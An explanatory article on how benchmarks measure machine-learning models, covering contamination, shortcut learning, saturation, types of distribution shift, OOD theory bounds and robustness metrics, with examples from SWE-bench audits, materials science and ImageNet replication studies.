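# Out-of-distribution generalisation and emergent capabilities as measures of model robustness: what they are and how to test them

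## What a benchmark score says, and when it misleads

Researchers usually measure a machine-learning model by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Partly because they distrust this method, they also study out-of-distribution generalisation and emergent capabilities, particularly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model generalises out of distribution when it still performs well on inputs that differ in a stated way from its training data. A capability is emergent when smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolation from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Whether researchers' distrust of benchmarks is fair depends on what conclusions a benchmark score can support.

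### Training, loss and scale

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Numbers called parameters determine the function's behaviour, and a large model has many billions of them. During pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model, much of it from the web. An algorithm adjusts the parameters a little at a time to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

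The training loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, the loss on that token is $-\log p$, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training loss is the average over many tokens. It tends to fall smoothly with scale, meaning the size of the training run in parameters, data or computation. The dispute about emergence starts from the fact that scores on particular tasks do not always improve so smoothly.

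A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, human raters or a checking program score them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Any of these stages can expose the model to material that resembles a test.

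### What a held-out test supports

A low training loss is weak evidence of how a model will perform on new data, because a model with enough parameters can memorise much of its training data. Researchers therefore hold some data back from training and score the model on that. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces this practice to the late 1980s. After funding AI researchers who promised far more than they delivered, DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, began to set narrow problems with public training data and to score entries on data the entrants had not seen.

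For a model $f$ and $n$ test items, each an input $x_i$ with a correct answer $y_i$, the result is an average error:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the scoring rule, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The $n$ test items matter mainly as a way to estimate the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average over everything the same source could have produced. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out the conditions under which the average error on the test items estimates $R(f)$. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them. The items must be independent draws from one distribution ("i.i.d.", or independent and identically distributed), and there must be enough of them. In the classic set-up, the training items come from that same distribution. A random split ensures this, for example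 by shuffling labelled photographs, training on most of them and testing on the rest.

If all this holds, the score is solid evidence of how often the model would err on further items from that source and how it ranks against other models there. It does not support claims about photographs from a different camera, let alone about image recognition in general. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500}$, or 1.8 percentage points, so the true figure for the whole source is probably within about 3.5 points of 80%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies this reasoning to language models and adds that questions in related groups, such as several about one passage, need a separate calculation because they are not independent.

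The assumption that training and test items are drawn at random from the same pool is doubtful for language models. Benchmark developers write or collect their items separately from the pretraining text, and outsiders mostly cannot check how the two are related. Of the 30 language models examined in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), only 9 had enough published information to judge the overlap.

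A test set can also lose its independence from a model that was never trained on it. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes prediction contests in which entrants submit a model, see its score on hidden data, adjust the model and submit again. After enough rounds, the model reflects feedback from the hidden data, so its score is no longer a fair estimate of how it would perform on new data.

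### Capability, performance and robustness

A benchmark score records a model's performance on one test under one set of conditions, which can differ from its capability, meaning what it can do under suitable conditions. On an account by Harding and Sharadin, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", so a failed attempt need not mean the capability is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. A model may likewise fail because it cannot produce the required answer format, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. Capabilities cannot be observed directly, so evaluators have to infer them from performance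 on varied tasks, as *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues.

The same model can score very differently when the test setup changes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real repair tasks from open-source Python projects. The research institute Epoch AI runs models on most of them inside a harness, the software that supplies prompts, memory and tools during a test. In February 2026, the institute overhauled the harness, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could process. When it reran key models, their performance improved significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

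Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions change in ways that should not matter, or that a competent solver could handle. The word covers two research programmes that are easy to confuse. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) notes that an image classifier can fail when the background is unfamiliar, and also when the image is changed too slightly for a person to see. Unfamiliar backgrounds arise in ordinary use, for example when someone photographs a cow on a beach. Invisible changes are typically made by an adversary searching for an input that will fool the model. Defence against adversaries has its own methods and literature, so from here on "robustness" refers only to changes that arise in ordinary use.

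### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It means the test is no longer independent of the model, and it is hard to rule out when the model was trained on a large part of the web. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) searched the web for the questions of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and used a language model to judge whether each item appeared there. It flagged 47% of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as present online. This method agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time, mostly because it missed cases, and an item that is online may not be in a model's training data. Even so, models tended to score higher on the flagged items.

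SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented recent case. The model receives a project's code as it stood before a repair, along with the original complaint, and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

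The auditors had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault was a test that requires a detail the task never mentions. In one problem, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for work the task doesn't describe. For example, one task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

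That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI estimated earlier. If none of them could be solved, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and 80.9% would be close to the maximum. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning includes the detail that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software.

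OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorised material, over 15 turns per task. For certain tasks, each model reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the problem, and Gemini did so when given only the task's identifier. This is strong evidence that all three had been trained on some of the problems, but the audit did not measure how many points they gained from it. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so the 80.9% score reflects both, and their net effect can't be calculated. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark.

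Developers may train a model on material that resembles a benchmark's tasks without using any of the benchmark's items. This is milder than contamination and breaks no rule, but *Training on the Test Task* (2024) finds that it also distorts comparisons between models and claims about emergence.

### Shortcuts

A high score can mislead even when the test items are unseen and the split is random, because the model may rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in this dataset but fails elsewhere. In a toy problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. A test from the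 same source could not have exposed this, because position, shape and size all give the right answer there.

A classifier trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, in some cases from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

In language benchmarks, the answer options often contain cues to the correct one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions with four options each, it reached 39%, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options, it reached 41%, where guessing gives 10%. A language model wrote MMLU-Pro's extra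 wrong answers, which seem to be easier to spot. Cleaning up a benchmark does not always remove such cues. The small model scored 87% on HellaSwag, an older benchmark, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of it.

These figures show that the cues exist, but as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge, it is less clear whether an ordinary model uses them when it can also see the question. Without the special fine-tuning, their model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model can also answer correctly from the options through legitimate reasoning. Balepur and colleagues discuss an item whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might reasonably infer that the question is about recycling. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) therefore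 concludes that a high options-only score does not by itself prove a benchmark faulty.

### Saturation

A benchmark can also stop distinguishing between the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level the benchmark allows. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below that level, the paper calls it stagnation. It measures how close the top models are with $S = \exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the gap's standard error. $S$ approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to that error. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an $S$ of 0.7 or more.

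That count deserves some caution. To stop very large test sets from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items in the standard error, instead of the number itself. On a 500-item test where the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 78%, their formula gives 0.97, or "very high" saturation, while the ordinary standard error gives 0.55, or "moderate". When they switched to the ordinary standard error, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it does not distinguish saturation from stagnation. Their finding that private test sets offer no protection is based on only four private benchmarks.

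When a benchmark is saturated, with scores close to the maximum, models have sometimes mastered the task. Accuracy on MNIST, an old test of reading handwritten digits, has reached about 99.87%, and it is sensible to conclude that machines can read handwritten digits. Saturation is misleading when models score close to the maximum without having mastered the task.

SWE-bench Pro, a 2025 coding benchmark, shows how quickly this can happen. OpenAI had recommended it as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era*, by Cao, Hong and colleagues, reports that scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, took up to two years to rise from 74% to 95%. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, then estimated that about 30% of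 the SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete repair can pass. Together with the sound tasks, they make up 75% to 77% of the set, depending on whether the human reviewers' count or the automated one is used. The best model scored higher than that, so some of its passes probably came on tasks with misleading prompts or with unstated requirements that it must have guessed or remembered. OpenAI does not give the spread among the top models, so the benchmark may not be saturated in the strict sense, but further gains on it would mean little.

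Writing a new fixed test therefore only delays the problem, in this case by less than a year. One alternative is to deliberately change the problems or their source and measure how much of the performance remains. Another is to look for abilities that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. Would either reveal more about what a model can do than the benchmark score does?

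## What "out of distribution" means

Changing a test is informative only if its designers can state what they changed, and relative to what. Let $x$ be an input, such as a question, and $y$ the correct answer. A source of examples is then a probability distribution over such pairs: $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)$ for the training data and $P_{\text{test}}(x,y)$ for the test. The test is in distribution (ID) if the two are the same, as a random split ensures, and out of distribution (OOD) if

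$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x,y).$$

Distribution shift is the difference between the training and test distributions. Nearly any two collections of text gathered separately will differ in distribution, so a useful claim about OOD performance has to specify the kind of difference and the training data used as the reference.

### Types of shift

The probability of an input $x$ paired with an answer $y$ is $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, where $P(x)$ is how likely the input is to occur and $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely the answer is to be right for that input.

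In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a developer might train a classifier to separate praise from complaints in kettle reviews, then test it on headphone reviews. The vocabulary differs, but the same sentence would count as praise in both.

In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint when said of software but praise when said of mascara. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives an example of concept shift over time, in which a negative word becomes slang for something good.

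Label shift is easier to see when the joint distribution is factored the other way, as $P(x,y) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$. The mix of answers, $P(y)$, changes, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital have pneumonia and 40% at another, and that pneumonia looks the same on X-rays at both. Suppose also that patients with pneumonia are twice as likely as those without it to produce a particular ambiguous scan. By Bayes' rule, a patient with that scan has an 18% chance of having pneumonia at the first hospital and a 57% chance at the second. A classifier that learned the first figure will miss cases at the second hospital, even though no scan there looks unusual.

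The names vary between authors. Hupkes and colleagues call a change in $P(y \mid x)$ "label shift", while Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, and many others call it "concept shift". The definitions above follow Zhao.

The type of shift also depends on what counts as part of the input. If each review comes with its product category, "it doesn't run" is no longer ambiguous, and moving from software to mascara becomes a covariate shift. A prompt that states the task removes ambiguity for a language model in the same way. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies what happens when relevant information is missing. The input may omit who wrote or labelled a text, and the model loses some of the text's content when it converts the words into numbers. A shift that would be purely covariate with full information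 can then behave like a concept shift, and corrections based on the visible text will miss part of it. For language data, the claim that only the inputs changed is therefore an assumption, and often nobody can check it.

### Inside and outside the support

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs to which it gives a positive probability. Test data can follow a different distribution from the training data and still lie entirely within the training distribution's support. For example, a classifier might be trained on photographs that are 90% daytime and 10% night, and have an error rate of 2% by day and 20% at night. On new photographs from the same source, its error rate is 3.8%. On a test that is half day and half night, its error rate is 11%, even though the training data included both kinds of photograph.

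Testers can predict this rise without labelled test data if only the mix has changed. They weight each labelled example from the training source by $P_{\text{test}}(x)/P_{\text{train}}(x)$, which is 5 for night photographs and about 0.56 for daytime ones. The method fails if the test contains infrared photographs and the training source has none, because the denominator is zero. Lin and colleagues call the requirement that this ratio stay finite "overlap". Outside the support, there are no training examples to reweight, so the model can succeed only by applying what it learned from other inputs.

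### A bound on the damage

How much can a shift cost? Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, state a general upper limit, which they use to frame experiments on models trained from scratch. If the loss on every example lies between 0 and $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R_{\text{test}}(f) \le \hat R_{\text{train}}(f) + 2B\,\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{train}}, P_{\text{test}}) + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

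The left side is the expected loss on the test distribution. On the right stand the average loss on $n$ training examples, a penalty for the shift and an allowance for sampling error. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of examples:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share nothing.

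This form of the sampling term applies to a model fixed before the $n$ examples were drawn. A model trained on those examples may have memorised them, so the first term on the right is best read as the loss on held-out examples from the training source.

In the day-and-night example, TV is 0.4, because the share of night photographs rises from 10% to 50%. With $B = 1$, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is $0.038 + 0.8 + 0.012$, or 85%, while the true error is 11%. Once TV reaches 0.5, the middle term alone equals $B$, the largest possible loss, so the bound gives no information.

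That cut-off is partly an artefact of the factor 2, which is unnecessary. For a loss between 0 and $B$, moving from one distribution to the other can raise the expected loss by at most $B$ times the distance. Without the factor 2, the limit in the example falls to 45%, and the bound remains informative at some distances above one half, although no version of it is informative at a distance of 1.

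A high upper bound on the error also doesn't mean the error will be high. Suppose every test photograph has a small date stamp in the corner and no training photograph does. The set of stamped photographs has probability 0 under the training distribution and 1 under the test distribution, so the distance between the distributions is 1, the maximum. But the stamp doesn't affect the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the corner. Models often give correct answers on data that researchers class as OOD. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, reports that GPT-4o answered 65.13% of one OOD set correctly.

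### Why some assumption is always needed

No learner can do well under every possible shift, and Zhao's monograph gives a short proof. The proof uses a set of inputs $A$ that occurs in the test but never in training. It compares two worlds in which the right answers are the same except on $A$, where every yes in one world is a no in the other. The training data are identical in both worlds, so the learner produces the same model. Each answer that model gives on $A$ is right in one world and wrong in the other, so in at least one world it errs on half of $A$ or more.

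In the star-and-moon pictures of Geirhos and colleagues, $A$ is the set of pictures with a star in a moon's corner or a moon in a star's. A learner could have classified those correctly only if it already preferred shape to position, or if it had seen training pictures that broke the usual pairing of shape and position.

Overlapping supports do not remove the problem, because the right answers might change. It is natural to hope that covariate shift is enough, since the rule linking inputs to answers then stays fixed. It isn't. The clearest account of what does suffice is a bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which Zhao's monograph sets out for a classifier $h$ that a learner picks from a set $\mathcal{H}$:

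$$\epsilon_{\text{test}}(h) \le \epsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda^*.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the expected error on each distribution. The distance $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest change, for any pair of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, in how often they disagree on the two sets of inputs. If no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can use a date stamp, the stamp adds nothing to the distance, which makes this a more relevant measure than total variation. The last term, $\lambda^*$, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves on both distributions. If it is large, no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ does well on both, and matching their inputs will not help.

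Ben-David and colleagues also proved that covariate shift and a small $\lambda^*$ do not guarantee success. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the distance must also be small, and once both quantities are small, the assumption of covariate shift is redundant. A good classifier for both distributions may exist even if the learner cannot identify it from the training data. So when a model does generalise to a new source, the result depends on how well the model's inductive biases fit that shift, and it doesn't justify a claim about shifts in general.

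### Out of which distribution?

Everything so far assumes that $P_{\text{train}}$ is known. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) says the boundary between ID and OOD has become "blurry" for models trained on much of the web. Hupkes and colleagues distinguish the pretraining data, the data for later training such as fine-tuning, and the test data, and a shift can occur between any two of these. They use the term "assumed shift" when researchers assume a shift without checking for it. Their example is BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, some of which are meant to measure generalisation. The training sets of the models tested on it were not public.

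The pretraining corpus is hard to use as the reference distribution, though it seems the obvious choice because it contains most of what the model has learned from. Zhao's monograph represents it as a mixture of sources, $P_{\text{pre}} = \sum_j \alpha_j P_j$, but outsiders rarely know the sources or their weights $\alpha_j$. Even if they knew both, the web is so varied that few kinds of text would fall clearly outside the support of $P_{\text{pre}}$, though many would be rare.

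One solution is to train a small model on a corpus whose contents are known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) studies typing errors as OOD input, using a 25-million-parameter model trained letter by letter on simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain virtually no typos, so a typo is outside the model's training distribution.

They then put single-letter typos into 5% of the words in MMLU exam questions and tested larger models on them. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. Suresh and colleagues also call these inputs OOD, but the label is less justified here because web text is full of misspellings. The altered questions are OOD relative to clean exam questions, but it is unknown whether they are OOD relative to the pretraining data, and a drop in accuracy is not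 enough to determine this.

Fine-tuning data are a more practical reference because the experimenter usually has them, but pretraining may already have covered the supposedly unfamiliar material. If a developer fine-tunes a model on English reviews and tests it on French ones, the test is OOD relative to the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data probably included plenty of French. Good performance would be evidence that fine-tuning on one language carries over to another, but very weak evidence that the model can handle a language absent from all its training data.

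A third choice is a family of tasks. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) models pretraining as a two-stage draw: first a task $\theta$ from a distribution $\pi(\theta)$, then data from that task. In one example, each task is a different linear relationship between inputs and outputs. A relationship the model has never seen is still ID if it comes from $\pi$, but OOD if it comes from a different distribution, such as one that favours much steeper slopes. The family has exact boundaries when the tasks are mathematical, but somebody has to choose the boundaries when the tasks are exam questions or programming jobs.

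Hupkes and colleagues provide a way to write that choice down. The experimenter starts from a base distribution that covers all the data in the experiment, picks a property $\tau$ of each example, such as its length or date, and states which values of $\tau$ go into training and which into the test. Others can then check a claim such as "OOD in length, relative to training problems of at most ten steps", but they cannot check "OOD" alone.

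Zhao's monograph treats the wording of prompts, the answer format and the scoring rule as parts of a language model's test distribution, $Q_{\text{eval}} = Q_{\text{prompt}} \times Q_{\text{format}} \times Q_{\text{score}}$. Prompts and formats belong there by definition because they are part of the input $x$, so the same exam question with a different layout can be a covariate shift. Changing the scoring rule is closer to concept shift. If one grader accepts "0.5" and another accepts only "1/2", the inputs are the same but the set of right answers has changed. The multiplication signs are only schematic, since formats and scoring rules usually go together. Multiple-choice questions are usually scored by exact matching, and essays by a human or a model. The broader view still explains how a model that handles a benchmark's subject matter well can score badly on the benchmark.

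### A taxonomy of tests

Hupkes and colleagues sorted 619 experiments from 449 papers along five axes. They recommend that researchers report where each new experiment falls on every axis.

| Axis | What it records | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why the researchers ran the test | Practical, cognitive (comparison with people), intrinsic (whether the model learned the intended task), fairness |
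| Generalisation type | What the model has to cope with | New combinations of known parts, grammatical structure, tasks, languages, domains, misleading cues |
| Shift type | Which part of $P(x,y)$ changes | Covariate, concept, full (both factors change), assumed, multiple |
| Shift source | How the difference arose | Natural, natural data split along a chosen property, one side generated, everything generated |
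| Shift locus | Which stages the shift lies between | Training and test, fine-tuning and test, pretraining and training, pretraining and test |

The shift source matters most for interpreting a result, because it determines how much control the experimenter had. Reviews from two different years are realistic, but they differ in products, writers and slang, so a fall in accuracy can't be attributed to any one of these. With fully generated data, an experimenter can change one property and keep the rest fixed, but the test may not resemble anything people use models for.

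### When an OOD test is only interpolation

Even a clearly stated shift may not be difficult for a model. The best evidence comes from materials science, where researchers train models on databases of crystals to predict properties such as formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) presents more than 700 OOD tasks, each of which leaves a whole group of materials out of training. In one kind of task, the model is trained without any compounds that contain magnesium and then has to predict the formation energies of magnesium compounds.

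Most of these tasks turned out to be easy. They scored predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the test set's average. On the largest set of results they present for left-out elements, a neural network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tasks. A much simpler method, boosted decision trees, did so in 68%. The failures were concentrated in a few nonmetals, mainly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

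To find out why, Li and colleagues examined how the models represent materials. A model converts each material into a long list of numbers, and similar materials get similar lists. They projected these lists onto a two-dimensional map and measured how densely the training data covered the area around each test material. They call a test "statistically OOD" if some property is distributed differently in the test data than in the training data, and "representationally OOD" if the test materials lie outside the region the training data cover.

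All the tasks were statistically OOD, but most were not representationally OOD. In one database, 76% of magnesium compounds lay in regions that the training data covered well, while 87% of oxygen compounds lay outside such regions. $R^2$ was close to 0 for the oxygen compounds outside and above 0.9 for the few inside. Earlier work had described it as an emergent ability of deep learning that models trained on simpler materials succeeded on those with five or more elements. Li and colleagues found that 92% of those materials lay inside the training region, so the models were interpolating, or filling in values between familiar examples.

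More training data steadily reduced the error when the test materials lay inside the region, but barely reduced it or even increased it when they lay outside. In the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials raised the error on left-out hydrogen compounds fivefold, even though the error on ordinary held-out materials kept falling. A researcher who tested only the easy tasks would have concluded that more data improves OOD generalisation.

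Using a model's own representation to decide what is OOD for it is somewhat circular, since a model that places new materials among old ones is likely to predict them well. The boosted-tree results partly address this problem, because Li and colleagues drew that map from descriptors that researchers had chosen in advance, and 93% of materials with an element from the fifth row of the periodic table still fell inside the region covered by the training data. The density measure is also imperfect, as some materials in well-covered regions had large errors. The exercise would be hard to repeat on a commercial language model because it requires access to both the training data and the internal representations. But for language models too, a category that looks new to people may contain little that is new to the model.

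### New, harder and OOD

"New", "harder" and "OOD" mean different things, though people often treat them as the same. An item is new if it did not appear in the training data. It is harder if a given solver is less likely to get it right. OOD describes the source of the items, and a single question is OOD only if the reference distribution gives it zero probability. Four cases show how these properties differ.

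If a model is trained on problems like "Ann has 34 apples and buys 57 more", with numbers up to 100, the same problem with a new pair of numbers in that range is still in distribution. A model that fails on it has failed an ordinary held-out test, probably because it memorised particular problems. Problems with six-digit numbers are outside the support of this training data, although the rule is still addition. They are probably within the support of a web corpus, which contains many six-digit sums.

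A model whose training ends before next year's exam is written can't have seen the exam, which rules out contamination. But the exam may not be out of distribution. If the syllabus and examiners stay the same, it may differ from past exams no more than they differ from each other. Some questions may also undergo concept shift, where the question stays the same but the right answer changes. For example, the answer to "What is the top rate of income tax?" can change from one year to the next, so a model that gets it wrong may just be out of date.

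A harder problem of a known kind is not necessarily OOD. If a set of olympiad problems is split at random into training and test sets, the hard problems in the test set are ID. Reviews of headphones are OOD for a model trained on reviews of kettles, though they are no harder. Problems can also be both harder and OOD, as when a model trained on problems of at most 10 steps is tested on 20-step problems. Failures may then come from the shift or simply from the greater number of steps. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, will solve 82% of the 10-step problems and 67% of the 20-step ones, even with no OOD effect. A tester has to allow for this drop before attributing failures to the shift.

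An exam question written backwards has the same content and answer as the original, and a person who knows it is reversed can still work through it, though this is tedious. Reversed questions look almost nothing like ordinary exam questions, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is near 1. It is harder to tell how far they are from web text, which includes an unknown amount of reversed text in puzzles and wordplay. Reversal also splits words into unusual tokens, which may make the question harder to read for reasons unrelated to the exam's subject. To separate the effects of unfamiliarity and tokenization, a tester could train a small model on a corpus known to contain no reversed text and compare it with one that has seen some, as Suresh and colleagues did with typos.

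## Measuring how much performance a shift costs

When Suresh and colleagues put typos into exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B lost 15.7 percentage points and GPT-5-thinking-nano lost 4.8. The smaller loss may reflect GPT-5-thinking-nano's much higher starting score rather than greater robustness, because on many shifts accurate models lose fewer points than weaker ones, even when nobody has tried to make them robust. Researchers have several measures of performance loss, and two measures can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

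### Five measures

OOD accuracy is the share of correct answers on the shifted test. The ID–OOD gap is the ID accuracy minus the OOD accuracy, and the relative drop is that gap divided by the ID accuracy. For worst-group accuracy, testers divide the inputs by region, hospital or some other property and report the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Effective robustness compares a model $f$ with other models:

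$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)).$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy to expect from a model whose ID accuracy is $x$. To find it, researchers run a set of reference models on both tests and fit a line to the results.

Suppose the reference models give $\beta(x) = 1.2x - 26$, with accuracies in per cent. Model X scores 80% ID and 76% OOD, and model Y scores 90% ID and 83% OOD. A typical model with X's ID accuracy would score $1.2 \times 80 - 26 = 70$% on the shifted test, so X has an effective robustness of +6 points. The same formula gives 82% for Y, so Y's effective robustness is only +1 point. Suppose also that half of the shifted photographs come from cities and half from the countryside. X scores 88% on the city photographs and 64% on the countryside ones, while Y scores 85% and 81%.

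| Measure | X | Y | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD accuracy | 76% | 83% | How often is the model right on the shifted data? |
| ID–OOD gap | 4 points | 7 points | How many points does the shift cost this model? |
| Relative drop | 5.0% | 7.8% | What share of its ID accuracy does the model lose? |
| Worst-group accuracy | 64% | 81% | How often is the model right on the group it handles worst? |
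| Effective robustness | +6 points | +1 point | Does the model do better under the shift than others with the same ID accuracy? |

Y is the better choice for anyone using one of these models on the shifted data, because it is right more often both overall and in its worse half. X is more interesting to a researcher, because something about it has reduced the drop in performance that the shift usually causes. But a small gap alone doesn't make a model good, since a model that guesses on both tests has a gap of zero.

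The gap and the relative drop can also rank two shifts differently. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that accuracy on MMLU questions fell from 65% to 55% when the testers added a distractor. On RAVEL, a test of factual recall, accuracy fell from 90% to 78% when they changed the worked examples in the prompt. The gap is larger on RAVEL (12 points against 10), but the relative drop is larger on MMLU (15% against 13%). Neither measure corrects for guessing. If guessing gets 25% on both versions of the MMLU questions, the model's score above chance fell by a quarter, from 40 points to 30.

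Worst-group accuracy is unreliable when groups are small. If a group has only 50 photographs and the model scores 64% on them, the standard error is 6.8 points. When many groups are this small, the one with the lowest score will often be lowest only by chance.

### How the measures arose

Effective robustness grew out of a check on whether researchers had overused their test sets. ImageNet, with more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, had guided image recognition for about a decade. Developers had tuned model after model on the same test images, and such reuse can leave a test set no longer independent of the models it tests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, following the original procedures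 as closely as they could.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. To find out why, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error into three parts. Write $L_S$ for the error on the original test set, $L_{\mathcal D}$ for the expected error on its source, and $L_{S'}$ and $L_{\mathcal D'}$ for the same quantities on the new set. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal D}) + (L_{\mathcal D} - L_{\mathcal D'}) + (L_{\mathcal D'} - L_{S'}).$$

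The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the original test images, the second is the effect of a shift between the two sources, and the third is sampling error. With 10,000 images, sampling error is about one percentage point either way, far too little to explain the drop. The later models lost less than the earlier ones, the opposite of what tuning would cause, since their developers had more rounds of feedback from the original test. On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method's fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

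The remaining explanation was a distribution shift, which Recht and colleagues had tried to avoid. Small choices in how annotators selected images evidently mattered, because accuracy returned almost to its original level when the new test included only the easiest candidates. The new images seem to have been harder for models but not for people, who scored about equally on the two ImageNet sets in a later experiment.

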